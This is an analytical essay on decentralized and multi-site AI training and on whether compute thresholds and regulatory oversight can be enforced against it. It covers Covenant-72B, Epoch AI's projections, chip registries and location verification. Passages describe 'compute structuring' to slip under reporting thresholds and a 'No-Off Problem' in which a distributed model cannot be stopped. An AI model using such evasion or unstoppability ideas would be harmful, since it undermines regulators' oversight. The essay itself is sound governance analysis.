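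The Bitcoin comparison concerns money, since Bitcoin mining chips can't train a language model. Epoch AI multiplies the network's capacity, about 943 exahashes per second, by one mining company's cost of $30 million per exahash per second, and gets nearly $30 billion of equipment. That equipment is spread among many owners, who built it because mining was profitable. The same sum would buy roughly a gigawatt of AI computing, enough for a run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A decentralized network can therefore attract investment on that scale if the rewards are good enough. AI training may not offer such rewards, especially when anyone with billions to spend could get more out of the same chips by putting them in one data center, as Epoch AI expects frontier companies to do.

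From the last two comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, and that with longer runs they could perform 50 to 5,000 times as much computation. It suggests that this leaves room for three to six more years of growth at the current rate. But the current rate is 20-fold a year, at which a 50-fold increase takes about 16 months and a 5,000-fold increase takes under three years. Three to six years is the result of using the fourfold annual rate at which the gap shrinks. At the correct rate, networks would run out of chips well before the five years they need to catch up, so Epoch AI has stronger grounds for its pessimism about this decade than it gives.

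### What happened in 2026

Epoch AI's forecast of a slow catch-up assumed that the largest decentralized runs would keep growing 20-fold a year, but so far they haven't. At that rate, starting from INTELLECT-1 in late 2024, the largest run would have reached about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP by late 2026. Covenant-72B used a fiftieth of that, and no larger multi-party run appears to have finished by early December 2026. The record rose 8-fold in two years, or a little under 3-fold a year. This rate is weak evidence about the long-term trend, because there are so few large runs that a single success could change it a lot.

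The setback had as much to do with people as with technology. Covenant AI, the company behind the record run, left Bittensor soon afterwards. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'*, Covenant AI's founder accused one of the network's co-founders of trying to regain control over the project. The remaining community planned a much larger run, which BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) described in April, but there is no sign that anyone completed it.

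The community did produce Teutonic-I, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, through a competition between June and August 2026. Participants each took the current best version, trained it further on their own, and submitted the result. A submission replaced that version only if it predicted text measurably better, which happened in 203 of 2,163 contests. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* reports an MMLU score of 75.3%, well above that of Covenant-72B, a model eight times the size. The developers don't identify the training data or say whether they checked it for test questions, so the scores may somewhat overstate the model's ability.

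This arrangement needs almost no bandwidth, because participants exchange only finished versions. It also makes the size of the run hard to define, because much of the computation went into challengers that lost. Nobody has published the total. Teutonic-I is therefore better evidence that small models have improved than that multi-party runs have grown.

Frontier companies rarely disclose how much computation they use for training, but Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the largest conventional training runs have kept growing 5-fold a year since Grok 4's release in July 2025, the largest as of December 2026 used about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about 10,000 times as much as Covenant-72B.

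Multi-party training has also fallen behind less wealthy competitors. Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford, finished pre-training a model on 18 trillion tokens in November 2026, according to Dial's *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (2026). The model uses 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters for each token, so the run took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) reports that the run used 11 Nvidia racks, or 792 chips, and that the project expected it to take about three months. Both projects got a similar amount of computation out of each chip, but Marin had about six times as many chips.

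### Linking a company's own data centers

Multi-site training faces few of these limits, because one company buys the chips and can pay for fast connections. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* described a design for a run drawing 10 gigawatts, more than the capacity of any US power plant. The design would place data centers beside 23 existing gas plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and connect them with a 4,800 km ring of fiber-optic cable. About 3.7 million chips would perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, a hundred times the training compute of Grok 4 and a hundred thousand times that of Covenant-72B.

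Unlike the internet runs, this design uses ordinary data parallelism and synchronizes after every batch. This is feasible because the batches are so large. Each has 1.1 billion tokens, and processing one with the imagined 72-trillion-parameter model would take all the chips almost 5 seconds. Epoch AI allows a quarter of a second for each synchronization, so that communication adds at most 5% to the training time. Light takes 24 milliseconds of that to travel the 4,800 km through the fiber. Sending the gradient in the remaining time requires links of 6 petabits per second, 100 million times the upload speed of a typical home connection.

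Such a network would cost about $410 million, with $290 million for laying fiber and $120 million for switches. This is less than 1% of the cost of constructing the data centers, excluding AI chips. The company can therefore use a fairly small part of its budget to avoid a hard algorithm design problem that a multi-party project would face.

Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer a single campus if they can get enough power for it. Long links can fail, every site needs its own permits and workers, and a future training method might need to send more data between sites than the network can carry. The reason to use several sites is that electricity is hard to get in one place. Utilities are wary of building for one enormous customer that might go bankrupt, and connection requests above 200 megawatts already took more than 55 months to process. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to build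 sites of up to a few gigawatts and to link them when they need more than about 10 gigawatts in total.

Companies had already taken steps toward training across several sites. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across nearby data center buildings, and Nvidia tested the training of a 340-billion-parameter model between two data centers 1,000 km apart. According to *multicluster training* (Lockwood), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the technique "scale-across" when he announced SpectrumX-GS networking technology in 2025. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reported that by November 2026, limits on power and cooling were pushing clusters of more than 100,000 chips beyond single data centers, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell were working on networks to connect them across regions. Clusters of that size draw well under the 10 gigawatts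 at which Epoch AI expected companies to prefer several sites, so the shift may be coming earlier than it predicted.

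## Can thresholds still be enforced when training is spread out?

A developer whose model is trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has the same duties under the EU AI Act whether the chips are in one building or in fifty cities. The California and New York laws also depend on total training compute. But spreading out the training makes the run harder for a regulator to notice, and it can make it unclear who the developer is.

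Regulators were not in a strong position even before training was spread out. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compared the approaches of the EU, the US and the UK and found that all three relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check. Regulators do have circumstantial evidence, because a frontier run in one place is hard to hide, but spreading the run across many sites removes some of this evidence.

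Cluster thresholds may not apply to dispersed chips at all, because the chips may not count as a cluster. Executive Order 14110 covered only machines in a single data center, and the Commerce Department's draft covered only machines connected by links about 300 times faster than those in the Orion-100B test.

A better definition of a cluster can fix this in principle. Scher and colleagues count any chips that their owners have networked to work together, and they limit a cluster's total memory as well as its speed, specifically to prevent illicit dispersed training. Their draft treaty also forbids governments from breaking up clusters to escape the definition. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also counts chips at many locations as one cluster, but only if a single entity controls them, which would include a company with twenty sites but not a network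 of independent volunteers.

### Covenant-72B against the thresholds

Covenant-72B, the largest multi-party run so far, used about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

| Threshold | Level | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | About 20 times too small |
| California and New York laws | 10²⁶ operations | About 200 times too small |
| Scher and colleagues, ban | 10²⁴ FLOP | About half the limit |
| Scher and colleagues, monitoring | 10²² FLOP | 48 times over |
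| Executive Order 14110, cluster (revoked) | 10²⁰ operations per second | Whole network hundreds of times too small |
| Scher and colleagues, cluster | 16 H100-equivalents or 1,280 GB of memory | Each participant over the memory limit |

The EU and state laws don't cover the model because its training used too little compute, and they wouldn't have covered it if it had been trained in a single building either. The network that trained it would have needed about four and a half years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

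Under the proposal from Scher and colleagues, American and Chinese inspectors physically present at the training facility would have had to approve the run before it started. It is hard to see how that would work for a run with at least 70 participants who came and went. But the proposal would also have applied to each participant separately. Each needed at least eight B200s, which together have about 1,500 GB of memory, so each would have had to keep the chips in a monitored facility whether or not anyone knew about the joint project.

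### Splitting a run into parts

Structuring is the practice of breaking a large cash deposit into several small ones to avoid a bank's reporting rules. Compute structuring similarly splits a training workload into parts that each stay below a reporting threshold. Kryś and colleagues worry that a developer could divide a run among several cloud companies, each of which would see only its own part. This used to be a poor option because the parts had to exchange so much data. Low-communication training makes it much more feasible, though the researchers are unsure how likely anyone is to try it.

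Whether splitting up a training run to avoid a threshold is a loophole or a violation depends on the rule. The EU counts cumulative computation, so splitting the run doesn't reduce what the developer has to report, and failing to report it would break the law. Under a cluster threshold that applies to each site separately, the same split could be legal.

Cloud companies might be able to detect structuring from their customers' network traffic if they shared information with each other. Kryś and colleagues think work on customer checks and monitoring is moving too slowly for that.

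Proposals to check cloud customers exempt those who use less than a certain amount of computing, because checking everyone would be a huge burden. In *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* (Hyperdimensional, 2024), the policy writer Dean Ball objected that the exemption also shows evaders what limit to stay under. He accepted thresholds as a temporary way to get the largest companies to talk to the government, but not as the basis for anything lasting.

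Ball was also unsure whether training would work across data centers with different owners or across different kinds of chips, and he thought a Folding@home-style run on home computers was unlikely. Separate owners have since trained a model together, Covenant-72B, at a scale well below the legal thresholds. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes from modeling that training on dispersed hardware could exceed the existing thresholds, but at a higher cost than ordinary training.

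### Noticing a run

How much a developer can hide by spreading out a training run depends on how visible the run would have been at a single site. Scher and colleagues think data centers with 10,000 chips can probably be found, are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect that finding those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

A training run the size of Covenant-72B would not use enough electricity to stand out, even at a single site. BLOOM, an open model from 2022, took a similar amount of computation, and Ansari reports that its training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, roughly what 120 households use.

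In March 2025, compute-governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that fears about companies splitting frontier runs among several sites were overstated. They wrote that only about a dozen companies owned enough computing power to train a frontier model, however many buildings it was in. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud companies already knew which customers were renting large amounts of computing power. Each site would still be too big to keep secret, and so would the construction work needed to lay fiber between them.

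Epoch AI's design for a 10-gigawatt run shows why thresholds are easier to enforce when a known company does the multi-site training. The design spreads 3.7 million chips across 23 sites, or about 160,000 per site, so every site would be large enough to be easy to find by Scher and colleagues' standard. One company would sign the power contracts, apply for the permits and own the finished model, and it would have a legal department and a lot of money to lose.

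The point about fiber is now weaker than the point about ownership, because Google has since trained a model across four American regions over links with far less capacity than Epoch AI's design needs. Transformer also warned that reinforcement learning requires fewer exchanges between chips, so a shift toward it might remove the need for large sites and new cables. Developers have made that shift, but Prime Intellect's largest reinforcement learning run was still centralized.

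Epoch AI concludes that, to the extent enforcement relies on training happening in large data centers, regulation can't reach models small enough to be trained over the internet. Today those are models of up to around 5 × 10²³ FLOP, which no law subjects to its strictest duties. The record for internet training rose 8-fold in the two years to December 2026, including nine months in which nobody beat Covenant-72B. At that pace, a little under 3-fold a year, it would pass the EU threshold in about three more years, in late 2029. At the longer-term rate that Epoch AI measured, 20-fold a year, it would take about one year.

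### Stopping a run

Kryś and colleagues also fear that a government might find a dangerous run and have no way to stop it. Alexander Long, of the startup Pluralis Research, had already named this the "No-Off Problem". In *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024), Long considers it the main risk of the kind of network Pluralis wants to build.

In an ordinary data center, a few people can decide to cut the power. In a fully decentralized network, the model keeps running as long as the remaining nodes have room for it, so nearly everyone would have to leave at about the same time to stop it. Those who left would give up income, because Long's design pays participants with part-ownership of the model, and new people might join for the same reward. Outsiders could try to ruin a training run by joining and contributing bad updates, but this becomes less effective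 as the network gets better at checking contributions. Long thinks the only remaining option might then be to physically disrupt the communications infrastructure.

Long nevertheless argues that open, collective training lowers the overall risk. No single company would control the model, and developers would have less reason to race each other if the best models came from pooling their chips. The training data and methods would be public, so outsiders could look for hidden flaws. Participants would also have to agree on any changes, which would stop someone from taking a private copy and removing its safeguards.

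That last benefit requires a model that nobody can extract from the network for less computation than it would take to train a new one. Covenant-72B falls far short of this, since every participant held a full copy. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a method that splits the model among participants so that the pieces are hard to reassemble. In one test, recovering a model of a given quality took at least 80% of the computation needed to train one normally, and a variant of the method raised this to about 100%. The condition may therefore be achievable, but the large runs so far haven't met it. Public training data isn't guaranteed either, as Teutonic-I's developers haven't identified theirs.

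The no-off problem is also still hypothetical, because existing networks depend on particular organizations and software. Covenant-72B relied on a validator to choose the contributions. After Covenant AI left Bittensor, there was no sign that the remaining community completed its planned larger run. Kryś and colleagues add that running a powerful model for many users normally takes specialized chips in data centers, where a government can intervene even after the model has spread.

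### Spreading capabilities more widely

The last of the four concerns is that decentralized training will give more people access to powerful models. Kryś and colleagues think this would matter most if the companies that now publish their models stopped doing so, because networks of volunteers could then become the main source of unrestricted models. They also point out that the methods used to improve a finished model work particularly well over slow connections.

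They reply that wider access has benefits. Collectively owned models could reduce the power of a few large companies, and people might let a network train on private data, such as conversations or car sensor readings, if the data never left their own machines. They also say governments should consider how much risk a decentralized model adds to that of models already available. Covenant-72B added little risk by this standard, since it performed about as well as a model Meta had released in 2023. If decentralized models stay far enough behind the frontier for defenses to be ready in time, governments may not need to intervene.

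### Is computing power the wrong target?

In his 2025 paper *It's just distributed computing*, Milton Mueller rejects compute governance along with most other plans to govern AI as a whole. He sees AI as a general function of networked computing, which depends on data, computing power, networks and software. On this view, controlling AI as such would mean controlling all four, or "total control of distributed computing". He would rather regulate particular uses of AI. Ansari calls this the strongest sceptical position in the literature and says that supporters of compute governance need to answer it.

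One answer is that enforcing a training threshold requires much less than total control, because the threshold applies to a small number of very large runs that need specialized chips. According to Ansari, fewer than two dozen facilities made advanced chips in 2023. With so few producers, large purchases can be tracked even if the chips are later spread across different places.

Mueller's objection becomes stronger as the amount of hardware that matters shrinks. With algorithms improving threefold a year, Scher and colleagues' limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to a single chip within about two and a half years to keep the same models out of reach. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that many small deployments, none of them noticeable, might together use as much computation to run models as one large deployment. Scher and colleagues don't want governments to monitor home computers, which is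 partly why they also propose restricting AI research.

### What could regulators do?

An open network has to advertise for participants, so a regulator can usually learn about it from the announcements. Covenant AI, Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Macrocosmos all publicized their runs. Enforcement is harder when a single owner or a small group disperses chips to avoid notice.

**Chip registries** would give each AI chip an identity and record its owner from the factory to its destruction. They would expose someone quietly accumulating chips, wherever the chips were, so they are one of the better ways to deal with training that is spread out. But a registry of new chips would miss the millions already in use. Scher and colleagues therefore want governments to find existing clusters through sales records, interviews and intelligence work, and to update the register every 90 days. Ansari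 rates registries as feasible in the near term, though a secure way to identify each chip still needs research. Manufacturers, sellers and data-center owners would bear the burden. Few individuals own more than 16 H100s, so the proposal would not affect most hobbyists.

**Location verification** would show whether a chip is where its owner says it is. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within a millisecond can't be more than 150 km away. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers could do this for under $1 million over several years. The method would help find smuggled chips but wouldn't reveal that a correctly declared chip was part of a dispersed run. Chips would need suitable software, and the versions most resistant to tampering don't exist yet. Every owner of a covered chip would have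 to accept being tracked, including the great majority with nothing to hide.

**Export controls** already limit how many advanced chips a restricted country can collect. Kryś and colleagues expect them to remain useful because low-communication training needs just as much computation. They suggest looking more closely at chip memory and at the connections within each machine, which still matter when the links between machines are slow. Export controls don't stop people from pooling chips they bought legally, and governments can't reliably check what happens to a chip after it is sold. The controls also affect harmless users in the restricted countries and cost chipmakers revenue.

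**Customer checks** would require cloud companies to find out who is renting large amounts of computing and why. If companies combined their records, the checks could expose structuring by showing that several moderate customers were really one large one. No system exists for sharing this information, and checks in one country can't cover providers elsewhere or people who use their own chips. Software can help identify AI training from power use and network traffic. It was right 95% of the time in tests on cooperative systems, but Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested it against deliberate evasion and that its accuracy falls when a run spans several providers. Cloud companies would have to do the work, and their customers would lose some privacy.

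**Whistleblower programs** are among the measures closest to being ready, according to Baker and colleagues, because they need no new technology. They could expose a secret training run however its organizers had arranged the chips, as long as someone who knew about it was willing to talk. They are therefore more promising against a company with hundreds of staff than against a small, loyal group. The missing pieces are mostly legal and organizational, namely safe ways to report, rewards, and protection that works even when the whistleblower's own government is behind the project. Employees who report take on personal risk, and their employers risk leaks and false accusations.

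Inspectors can confirm what is in a building and could start with existing technology, but they would need legal access and a list of sites. International inspectors monitor about 700 nuclear facilities, while the world's 15.7 million H100-equivalents would occupy almost a million sites if they were split into groups of 16. Scher and colleagues would require governments to gather AI chips into few enough places for inspectors to cover. Large data centers could stay where they are, under the same owners. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into someone else's building and use them remotely, so the burden of making dispersed training detectable would fall heavily on people who weren't doing it.

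With most of these measures, a regulator would learn who has the chips and where, but little about what the chips are computing. For that, Baker and colleagues look to security features inside the chips and to devices that record the data passing between them. Because both would give governments considerable power over private computing, the researchers want to limit monitoring to projects that use thousands of chips for months. That would leave a network the size of Covenant's unmonitored. Ansari cites an estimate that chips able to securely report their own use would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years to get enough of them into service.
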